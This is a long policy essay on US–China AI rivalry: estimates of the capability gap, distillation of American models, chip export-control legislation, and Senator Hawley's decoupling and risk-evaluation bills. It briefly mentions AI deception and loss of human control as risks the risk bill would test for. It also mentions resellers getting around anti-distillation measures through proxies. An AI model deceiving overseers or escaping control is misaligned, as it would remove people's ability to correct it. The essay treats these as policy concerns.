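Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary considerably, mostly because they measure different things. The research institute Epoch AI compares models on general capability and converts the difference into time. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adjusts Epoch's average. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects several other estimates, including one by Mozilla for open-weight models. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on a single test.

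| Estimate | Gap | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's average, in ChinaTalk | about 7 months | General capability, with models dated by public release |
| ChinaTalk's own adjustment | about 9 months | The same, allowing for models that American laboratories hold back |
| Epoch on GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, in Tom's Hardware | 6 to 7 months | One Chinese and one American model |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6 months | Open-weight models against the best models of any kind |
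| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | 3 percent | Scores on the LiveBench test |

The smallest gap in the table, on LiveBench, should worry Americans least. DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4, but when several strong models score above 80 on a test, a small difference in points can conceal a larger one on harder work. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, though Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, warned that such rankings shift. On a broader index by the firm Artificial Analysis, which Tom's Hardware cited at about the same time, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47. A single model's ranking does not settle much either, since Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of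 AI* (2026).

ChinaTalk's adjustment is a personal estimate, but the reason for it is sound. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly, so comparing release dates makes the American lead look shorter than it is. The adjustment matters for Bannon's plan because Chinese developers cannot easily learn from unreleased models.

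All these figures are averages over many skills. ChinaTalk's evidence suggests that Chinese models come closest to American ones in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself over many steps. The small gap there is unfortunate because much AI research is software work, so a model that codes well can help build its successor. It can also help break into other people's systems.

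### How much of Chinese AI comes from America

The best estimate in ChinaTalk's article of how much China gains from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Given how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put America about 13 months ahead. The measured gap is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference, about 6.5 months, to distillation. It had little evidence to calibrate this number, mainly DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, and other estimates vary widely.

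ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit is somewhat larger, because followers have other advantages. They can buy last year's training data and practice environments for a fraction of the original price, read about techniques that others have shown to work, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help, China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

Those who doubt Bannon's premise can point to Chinese ingenuity. The Business Times credited the recent gains to China's growing expertise and to researchers' skill in adapting models to domestic hardware, and added that the gains raise questions about the usefulness of export controls. Lea wrote that China's progress cast doubt on how long American supremacy in AI could last. ChinaTalk disagreed, arguing that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with less to find more shortcuts,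 and that Chinese researchers' efficiency tricks soon spread to American laboratories.

The effect of chips is easier to see. After the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it lacked advanced chips. Tom's Hardware, which relayed the report, wrote that these rules and the new defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips, but they are much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform one or two quadrillion operations per second, depending on the precision of the numbers, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion. On paper, China would need about 20 Ascends to match one Rubin. Qian pointed out that China's abundant electricity does not solve the problem, because power is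 of little use without chips and memory to run on it.

Distillation is harder to stop than a shipment of chips. In February Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese companies, including about 13 million from a campaign by the developer MiniMax that focused on coding. In September it attributed 151 million to Alibaba. The Chinese government denies that Chinese companies extract capabilities from American models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Customers who use a model to write software also have to see the code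 it writes and the steps it takes, and a competitor can learn from these even if the reasoning is hidden.

Bannon is therefore right that Chinese developers owe a great deal to American technology, but he is wrong that America gives them everything. On the Institute for Progress's numbers, ending distillation completely would set China back about half a year. American rules already keep the most advanced chips out of China, so any further gains from a quarantine would have to come from cutting off what is left. Bannon has overestimated China's dependence on imports before. In Stepman's account of the 2025 speech, he wanted to cut off the Iranian oil that supposedly supplies 80 percent of China's energy, although China gets most of its energy from coal.

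### How much time a cut-off could buy

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the American nuclear programme on 1 January 1947, almost 17 months after the bombing of Hiroshima. A new AI regulator would presumably take about as long to set up, so it matters how long a quarantine could hold China off.

Suppose Chinese models are *g* months behind, and that after the cut-off China advances at a fraction *r* of its previous pace. If American capabilities stand still, China catches up after *g*/*r* months. With a four-month gap, which is within Mozilla's range, and China's pace cut in half, that takes 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 months. To keep China from catching up for 17 months, the cut-off would have to slow it to 4/17, or about 24 percent, of its previous pace.

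| Gap today | Time to today's frontier at half pace | Pace that would buy 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 24 percent |
| 7 months | 14 months | 41 percent |
| 9 months | 18 months | 53 percent |

Whether the plan is feasible depends heavily on how far Chinese AI trails American AI. If the gap is nine months, the plan needs only to halve China's pace, which is ambitious but imaginable. If it is four months, Chinese progress would have to collapse, and nothing in the current evidence suggests that it would.

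The calculation favors Bannon's case in two ways. It assumes that the quarantine takes full effect on the first day, although smuggling, proxies and stockpiled chips would weaken it for a while. It also ignores models and data that China already has or might steal later. The assumption that China's pace is constant may work against his case, since a chip shortage could slow China more with each generation of models that needs more chips.

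The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers would be about 13 months behind the American frontier, instead of seven, if they had to rely on their own compute. Covering seven months' worth of progress in 13 months means advancing at about 54 percent of the old pace. As a rough check, this suggests that the assumed halving is a reasonable guess for the effect of ending distillation, as long as Chinese compute keeps growing as American compute did. Extending the lead to 17 months would require another four months from restricting chips. If each doubling of the American advantage in compute is worth the same amount of time, the four doublings in a 16-fold advantage are worth 3.25 months each. A 17-month lead would then need an advantage of about 38 to one, so China would have to lose more than half of the compute it would otherwise have. That would be hard to achieve through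 customs enforcement, though closing the rental market abroad would be a start.

Legislation is slow as well. If the quarantine had begun on the day of the Assembly, eight months would end in May 2027 and 17 months in February 2028. Guthrie said a bipartisan bill on AI guardrails might not come until 2027. Under the pessimistic assumptions, China could reach today's frontier while Congress was still writing the law, which strengthens Bannon's case for starting with an executive order.

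But Bannon does not want American capabilities to stand still. If American companies advance at a fraction *s* of their previous pace, the lead after *t* months is *g* + (*s* − *r*)*t*. With a four-month gap, China at half pace and America at full speed, the lead after 17 months is 4 + 0.5 × 17 = 12.5 months. China never catches up, so Washington could take as long as it liked over its commission. However, the commissioners would begin work with systems 17 months more advanced than the ones that had frightened people into creating the commission. A longer lead over China does little for safety if American companies use the time to race each other.

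A slowdown would make better use of the quarantine than either a halt or full speed. If the quarantine halves China's pace, American companies could halve theirs and keep a four-month lead for as long as the quarantine holds. Bannon might agree, since NPR reported that he wanted a slowdown but no halt. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion without needing a full quarantine. Limiting American companies' compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding new models back for another six months of testing would also deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new material, so the gap between the two countries' public models might hardly change. Bannon had already asked Trump for testing before release, in the Humans First letter in May. However, delaying release would not slow development inside the laboratory, where the first superintelligence would appear.

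If China depends on America as much as ChinaTalk argues, the United States can regulate alone without giving up too much, and the race argument is much weaker. But Washington could also more easily conclude that it doesn't need a treaty with Beijing.

### Chinese researchers in American laboratories

The proposal to expel Chinese nationals is the weakest part of the plan, judged by the plan's own goal of keeping American laboratories ahead. NPR cited a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who were working at American companies or universities in 2019. Years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions. Qian gives the same figure for 2025 and adds that researchers from China made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. An expulsion would remove a smaller share, since some of them will have become Americans,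 but it would still be a large loss for the laboratories.

Sending Chinese researchers home would also give China expertise that Bannon wants to deny it. He said in 2025 that America should send Chinese students home because the Communist Party needs technical knowledge to succeed. This makes some sense for a student who has not yet learned much, but very little for a researcher who has spent five years at a leading laboratory and knows which methods work, because that knowledge is part of what the quarantine is meant to keep out of China.

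Chinese laboratories now struggle to recruit such people. They have less compute for experiments and pay roughly an eighth of what American laboratories pay, according to Qian. She concluded that the movement of talent would not matter much during a slowdown. But her conclusion depends on people being free to stay, which an expulsion would prevent. Some would go to London or Singapore, and others would return to China, where DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and could gain a lot from a few dozen experienced arrivals.

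A hawk could defend the proposal on security grounds. ChinaTalk thinks spying is one way China may benefit from American work, Chinese citizens may have relatives whom the state can threaten, and a single theft of a model's parameters could undo years of export controls. These serious concerns seem to call for strict limits on who can access the parameters, regardless of nationality, since a rule based on nationality would miss an American spy and drive out many people who had no intention of spying. The 87 who stayed are some evidence that most would rather be in America, though staying doesn't prove loyalty.

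### A Chinese superintelligence built without American help

As reported, Bannon's speech and interview include no plan for what to do if China builds superintelligence by itself. The second step of his argument is that China is shut down, and the later steps assume this. If the estimates above are right, a cutoff would slow China, but China would continue with its own chips and engineers and have a strong incentive to stop relying on other countries' goodwill.

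The history of the Atomic Energy Commission gives cause for concern. The 1946 law that created it also stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, still tested its own bomb in August 1949, less than three years after the commission opened, and Britain followed in 1952. The commission put the technology under civilian control, but it also ran the factories that made the weapons and oversaw an enormous expansion of the arsenal. An AI agency on that model could easily end up sponsoring an American superintelligence.

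Delay could still help. A year or two might be enough for researchers to learn how to control more powerful systems, or for an accident to change minds in Washington and Beijing. China may also want an agreement more if it has fallen well behind than if it expects to overtake the United States, since a mutual halt would spare it from losing. Hawks who make this argument see pressure as a way to get an agreement, and the quarantine could provide that pressure if Washington offered to relax the restrictions in return for inspections.

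Bannon wants to shut Chinese AI down and has not proposed that exchange. A government that expects to be shut out whatever it does has no reason to bargain. Beijing already has some cause for alarm. Two days before the Assembly, Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, published an article naming Claude and GPT as tools that make it easier to find and exploit software weaknesses. If America cut China off while its own companies kept building, Chinese officials would be less likely to believe any later promise to stop.

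The quarantine would also make it harder to reach the broad scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bannon signed, requires before its proposed prohibition could be lifted. NPR cited research showing that American and Chinese scientists have collaborated on AI more often since 2018 than scientists from any other two countries. A ban on exchanging knowledge would end much of that work, and scientists in each country would have to judge the danger without seeing the other's evidence.

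## Chip export controls, where AI safety advocates and China hawks work together

Bannon's quarantine would cover chips, models, knowledge and people, but AI safety advocates and China hawks have backed bills together only on chips. Since 2022, the US government has used export controls, which limit sales of goods abroad, to keep the best AI chips out of China. By December 2026 Congress was close to writing tighter controls into law, though much of the technology industry opposed them.

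### Why one policy suits both groups

Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, gave the hawks' reason for supporting the controls in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025): "We must starve China of the compute they need to compete." Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, thinks a shortage of chips is the main thing keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI.

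Safety advocates want to limit the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a Substack essay by someone who works on the controls, sets out the usual argument that everyone wants to avoid extinction, the danger grows as powerful AI spreads, and controls slow the spread. The writer accepts that controls reduce the danger but thinks many American researchers overlook that people who agree the most powerful systems should be in few hands may still disagree about whose. A Chinese researcher, for example, has no obvious reason to prefer American hands.

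Advocates also support the controls because a longer American lead gives laboratories time to test their systems without being overtaken, and because chips are easier to monitor than ideas such as algorithms. American companies design the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch companies supply the machines, so a government can count what the supply chain produces.

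An American lead over China is enough for the hawks, but safety advocates get what they want only if American companies use the extra time to be careful, which no export control requires. Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls in September for a slower pace are some evidence that companies might, but those calls are not binding.

### From the H20 to the H200

American policy has changed direction several times since 2025, mostly over two Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department rates chips by "total processing performance", the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 148 × 16 = 2,368. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip fetches data, also matters, particularly for inference (running finished models). The figures below come from Nvidia's published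 specifications.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Banned in April 2025, allowed again from July |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Not allowed |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the existing export limits, one of which began at a processing performance score of 2,400, and the chip scores 2,368. It has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power but more than four fifths of its memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training large models and very good for running them.

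The administration announced a ban on H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed it a few months later. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, who told Trump that America gains if China depends on American chips. In August Trump said the government would take 15 percent of the licensed sales. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) connects that figure to the H200, but only the H20 was for sale then. In December he allowed sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, with the government taking 25 percent. Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) describes this as a departure from the long-standing American position that national-security controls are not negotiable.

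The Commerce Department wrote the new policy into a rule in January 2026. Exporters had to certify that their Chinese customers would keep the chips away from the military, and shipments of each chip could not exceed half of its American sales. Khawam estimated that the cap still let in nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make that year. That would have tripled China's supply of new AI chips. The Institute for Progress's figures imply 3.25 months per doubling of compute, so a tripling would take roughly five months off the American lead. This estimate is probably too high because it ignores the chips China already has and those it rents abroad, but it shows why hawks fought over a rule that the administration presented as strict.

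Several parts of the right objected. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling the H20 was "a strategic misstep". In October 2025 Bannon repeated his complaint that American companies were arming China (RealAmericasVoice, 2025, *BANNON*). Two Republicans, Senator Jim Banks and Representative Brian Mast of Florida, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, turned the complaint into bills.

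Fewer chips may have reached China than the arguments suggest. The committee disclosed in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, as International Business Times UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick* reported. Not all of those chips were necessarily delivered. Nvidia has since said it stopped selling licensed H200s, and it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

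### The GAIN AI Act

Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren filed the GAIN AI Act on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (Congressional Record, 2025). Congress passes this defence bill every year, so lawmakers like to attach measures to it that might fail on their own.

The amendment would have given American customers first refusal. Under the standalone version, published as the U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company that wanted a licence to sell advanced chips to China had to certify that it had:

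- offered the chips publicly to American buyers for at least 15 business days, and given those buyers preference;
- no backlog of American orders, and no reason to expect one in the 12 months after the export;
- not given foreign buyers better prices or terms.

Without the certificate, the Commerce Department had to refuse the licence. In a shortage, this rule about queues came close to a ban, because an exporter could hardly have signed the certificate honestly. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked out about 12 months ahead in late 2024, and in the summer of 2025 Huang told investors that "everything's sold out".

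The main group on the safety side was Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson that lobbies for AI safeguards. It wrote to Senate leaders with American Compass, a conservative economic think tank whose gala Hawley later spoke at. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, MacKenzie quoted Carson calling the measure "a major win for U.S. economic competitiveness and national security". Warren made a similar case in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), complaining that American startups were waiting in line behind China's technology giants.

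It is hard to find a safety argument for the act. It would have redirected chips from Chinese companies to American ones. That would limit the number of leading developers, which safety advocates want, but it would also speed up the developers they most want to slow.

The Senate passed its defence bill in October by 77 to 20, MeriTalk reported, though the vote was on the whole package. Nvidia and the White House then lobbied against the act, and the final version of the bill omitted it in December. Banks later told Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million to fight the act.

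### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 18 December 2025, days after the H200 decision. The bill treats chips like weapons, which Congress has had a right to review before export since 1976, instead of ranking customers. As introduced, it would cancel existing licences for China and several other countries and freeze new ones until the government had submitted a strategy. After that, the Commerce Department would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before approving a sale and certify that the buyer would not help a hostile military, that American customers would not face shortages, and that the sale would not erode the American advantage in total installed processing power.

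Khawam explained that the version that reached a committee vote in January 2026 had two tiers. Congress would review sales of chips such as the H200, and the government would have to refuse licences for anything much stronger, with no waivers. The government would also have to refuse any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that crossed the lower threshold, so that no company could design another chip like the H20 to get around the rules.

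The review tier would give Congress little power to stop a sale. Both chambers would have to pass a resolution and the president would have to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has blocked a sale. Review would mainly make sales slower and more public, whereas the second tier is a ban.

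The bill's listed supporters were American Compass, ARI and FDD Action, the lobbying arm of a hawkish think tank. Carson said that "advanced chips are the foundation on which advanced militaries are going to be built", and Mast said in the same release that America "must win the AI arms race". Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has warned about AI catastrophe for years, compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His company also competes with Chinese laboratories, so restricting chip sales would serve his commercial interests as well as address his fears.

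The bill divided Trump's supporters. The activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and warned that a Democratic House could use it to approve sales. She was wrong, because the bill only lets Congress block sales. David Sacks endorsed a post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority. Around a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticism within two days, and two of their posts contained the same typo. Model Republic, which documented the posts, did not identify anyone who had paid for them. Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the posts, but Mast blamed Huang.

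The committee passed the bill on 21 January by 42 to 2, with one member voting present. According to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*, hawkish Republicans found common ground with the movement's AI sceptics, who distrust Trump's deference to technology companies. In the spring Banks introduced a Senate version with two other Republicans and three Democrats. *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) quotes him describing "an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party" whose winner would decide global military superiority. In July the Senate's draft defence bill included the act, along with the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act, which covers locating chips after export.

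A scandal finally moved Congress to act. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Washington suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. American authorities also suspect her of spying, which Beijing denies, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later with Trump's support. On 1 December he told lawmakers under oath that some chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that he had never believed Alice Huang was a spy.

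House and Senate leaders then agreed to put the three bills in the final defence package, and Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. The AI OVERWATCH Act would now bar Blackwell-class chips from China for at least 18 months. The package was not yet law when Eastland reported this, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that, on the morning of Huang's Senate hearing, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent.

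This history suggests that safety advocates mattered less than their supporters and critics think. ARI's support did not save the GAIN AI Act when Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and the hawks had 42 votes in committee for a bill they would have backed without any safety group's help.

### What China did in response

Some of China's behaviour is what we would expect if the controls feed the race. In July 2026 a spokesman for the Chinese embassy told Washington to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has also imposed sweeping export controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

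China's most striking reaction came after the US loosened its controls. When Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in 2025, Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", a very poor choice of words given China's memory of the opium trade. Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip, and a few weeks later, according to Phenomenal World, the internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. After the H200 decision, Beijing again told technology companies to pause their orders, then gave some of them conditional approval while reportedly requiring them to buy domestic chips as well.

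Khawam suggested that, besides the official reason of security, China refused the H20 to protect its own chipmakers and to hold out for something better. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought China's reluctance over the H200 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Both could be right. Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, said imports would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently and were meant "to catch up better".

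Beijing backs domestic chips both when Washington tightens controls and when it loosens them. This weakens the main commercial argument against controls, that excluding Nvidia would give Huawei a protected home market, because Beijing was already protecting that market itself. The controls may still affect Chinese policy, since fear of being cut off again may drive the chip programme in both periods. Nobody has good evidence on what China would have done without any controls. The House bill would order the Director of National Intelligence to determine whether access to American chips would make the Party reduce its efforts, which is a reasonable question to ask before cancelling every licence.

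Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's R1 model shows the controls fail either way. If DeepSeek built it without restricted chips, China can manage without them, and if it obtained the chips illegally, the controls can be evaded. But a company can do impressive work with limited hardware and still achieve less than it would have with more. Pottinger told Congress that Alibaba's top AI scientist had put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most, mainly because of a lack of compute. Another Chinese scientist thought the gap might be widening. These scientists have some incentive to exaggerate their shortages, since their government hands out the subsidies, but their accounts match what the hawks claim.

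A separate concern is Chinese researchers' trust. Zilan Qian has argued that Americans should stop calling export controls "AI safety" because the label makes the whole subject look like a cover for containing China. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to her, recounts her examples, which include Americans who assumed that a Chinese colleague would help with research on the controls. The reply agrees that this was foolish, but argues that different institutions can handle export controls and safety cooperation, and that some cooperation on safety frameworks has succeeded while controls were in force. Both sides rely on anecdotes, and the success of some cooperation doesn't show how much more there might have been.

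The model of restraint and racing, in which China would hold back only if it put *p*, the chance of American restraint, above 2/3, helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose chip controls make China more afraid of holding back while America races, so that the value of that outcome falls from 0 to −1. Restraint is then worth 5*p* − 1 to China and racing is still worth 2 + *p*, so the threshold rises to 3/4. But if the controls also make racing less productive, lowering each racing payoff by one point, the threshold falls to 1/2. Controls that work can therefore make an agreement more attractive to Beijing, but if they leak, China is insulted and still gets most of the chips.

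### Did safety advocates help start a new cold war?

The chronology mostly contradicts critics of the alliance who accuse safety advocates of helping to start a new cold war with China. Trump's 2017 national security strategy described China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. Tariffs followed, and Congress used the defence bill for 2019 to bar federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment. The Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022 extended a policy that both parties already favoured. Phenomenal World, which is hostile to the rivalry, attributes it to security officials, industrial policy and technology companies seeking markets, and gives no role to people worried about extinction.

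Safety advocates can more fairly be criticized for adopting the hawks' language when they joined the campaign for these bills. MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* quotes ARI calling chips the "jet engine" that would keep the American industry ahead. In its version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, the committee asked the administration for an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Republicans who hear from both hawks and safety groups that chips decide who wins have little reason to conclude that winning might be dangerous.

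The advocates could reply, probably correctly, that an argument about extinction would have gained them nothing on a committee that was going to vote on China. But the technology industry also argues against domestic limits on the premise that America must stay ahead, and a group that has told senators the same thing will find it awkward to tell them next year that America should slow down. This drawback is a conjecture, because no poll or study has measured whether the campaign made lawmakers less open to an agreement with Beijing.

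### Something to trade, and something to count

The controls annoy Beijing, but their defenders say the restrictions also give Washington something to offer in a negotiation. There is decent evidence that China wants the chips. It made access to them a priority in its dealings with the Biden administration, and its companies have since asked for millions of them. In November 2026, Chinese AI companies were also trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity abroad before Congress could stop them.

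But Washington has already sold access to chips twice, for 15 and then 25 percent of the revenue, and neither deal is known to have included anything on AI safety. The bills would also make a later exchange harder. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argued that they would turn a bargaining chip into law that a future president "could not trade away over dinner". Hawks want that, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to exchange chips for inspections.

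Congress took a similar step in 1998 when, worried about technology reaching China, it moved control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department. It did not let the president move them back until the defence bill for 2013, and even then it kept the ban on exports to China. The chip ban's 18-month minimum is much shorter, and would run out around the middle of 2028 if Trump signed the package in December. Negotiators could use that date as an occasion for a deal if officials in Washington planned for one. A full treaty would go to the Senate anyway, and Congress could amend the chip law at the same time. The law would mainly block smaller exchanges that might come before a treaty, such as a shipment of better chips in return for a visit to a data center.

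The claim that controls make limits easier to enforce is partly sound. Enforcing a treaty that capped computing power would require knowing where the chips are, and export licensing gives the United States officials, records and legal powers to track them. But those officials already struggle to do so. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security concluded that the January certificates faced "significant verification challenges", since buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China. Phenomenal World put the Chinese black market for chips at $1 billion.

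A strict ban may also make it harder for Washington to count China's AI chips, which is the first step in verification. On Khawam's figures, if China had imported everything the January rule allowed, about two thirds of its new AI chips in 2026 would have come from American companies that knew how many they had sold. Under a ban that held, all of them would come from Chinese factories, and American officials would have to estimate the factories' output from outside.

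This difference between the two groups is clearest on remote access. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggested restricting all chip sales while letting Chinese companies rent computing power broadly, with monitoring for dangerous work. The chips would stay under American control, and Chinese developers could keep building ordinary products. The paper predicted that Beijing would find this condescending but still considered it better than the present arrangement. Congress is instead moving to restrict remote access. The AI OVERWATCH Act now contains language, backed by Republican senator Dave McCormick, to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centers. In November, the Commerce Department had already begun to close off the clusters large enough to train advanced models.

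## Senator Hawley's bills on AI risk and on separating from China

The chip bills would leave most other contact between American and Chinese AI researchers legal, but Senator Josh Hawley would end nearly all of it. He and a Democrat have also written a bill that would make the government test the most powerful AI systems and plan for superintelligence. Few politicians hold both positions as explicitly, and his bills show how the two can be combined in legislation.

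### What the decoupling bill would forbid

Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek alarmed investors with a cheap and capable model. His office described the aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity" in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. The bill has separate bans on trade, research and investment.

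The trade ban would start 180 days after the bill became law. Nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property that came from China, or export any to China. The technology covered includes chips, memory, hard drives, operating systems and cloud services made to run AI. The bill's definition of AI includes any automated process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which describes much ordinary software. Deliberate violations would carry the criminal penalties of existing export law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

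The research ban has no such delay. It would stop American citizens, permanent residents, companies and universities from doing AI research inside China, or anywhere in collaboration with an "entity of concern". The bill defines that term as every university, laboratory and company organised under Chinese law, including Hong Kong and Macau, along with the government, the Party and the army. A second clause forbids passing information about AI research to or from any of them.

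A company or university that broke the research ban could face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Offenders would lose their federal contracts, grants and licences, and could get no federal financial assistance for five years. The ban carries no prison term, but the bill would add the offence to the immigration law's list of aggravated felonies, for which the government can deport permanent residents. The threat of deportation would frighten Chinese-born scientists in American laboratories more than the fine.

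The investment ban is much narrower. Starting a year after enactment, Americans could not own part of or lend to a Chinese AI company that helped the military, built surveillance tools or was implicated in human rights abuses. An American fund could therefore keep its shares in a Chinese developer of translation software with no such ties, even though an American professor could not write a paper with a Chinese colleague on how to stop AI systems from deceiving people.

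The bill looks hastily drafted. It lists "tenor" processing units, presumably meaning tensor processing units, a kind of AI chip. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill would damage the American technical dominance it was meant to protect. According to the U.S. Congress record, in July 2026 Hawley was still its only sponsor and it had not left the Judiciary Committee. It is unlikely to pass, so it is mainly useful as a guide to what Hawley wants.

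### What the risk bill would require

Eight months later Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H200 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them at full speed would reach the threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A cluster of 100,000 would take less than two weeks. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer, so only developers with very large clusters are likely to be affected.

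The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model parameters. Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests, use red teams that attack a system as a skilled adversary would, and give the developer a report.

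The bill sets no minimum score for release, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a system that did terribly on every test. The ban on release also applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so a laboratory could go on using a dangerous model internally. But the duty to take part begins earlier, when a developer takes steps to start a training run, so the department could at least ask questions before release.

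The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of human control, deception by an AI system, use of a system as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties and the labour market. The definition of lost control is broad enough to cover any system that deviates from its operators' rules, which most chatbots do regularly.

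The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could work alone for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Because the definition includes AI that only matches people, it could apply to a system years before most safety advocates would call it superintelligent. The department would advise Congress on how close tested systems were to superintelligence and develop options for "preventing or managing" it, including nationalisation.

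Nationalisation could make restraint more or less likely. It would take the most dangerous work away from companies competing for customers. But the Department of Energy also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and Beijing might see a superintelligence programme run by the same department as the Manhattan Project that some hawks have asked for. The bill does not call for a treaty or talks with other countries.

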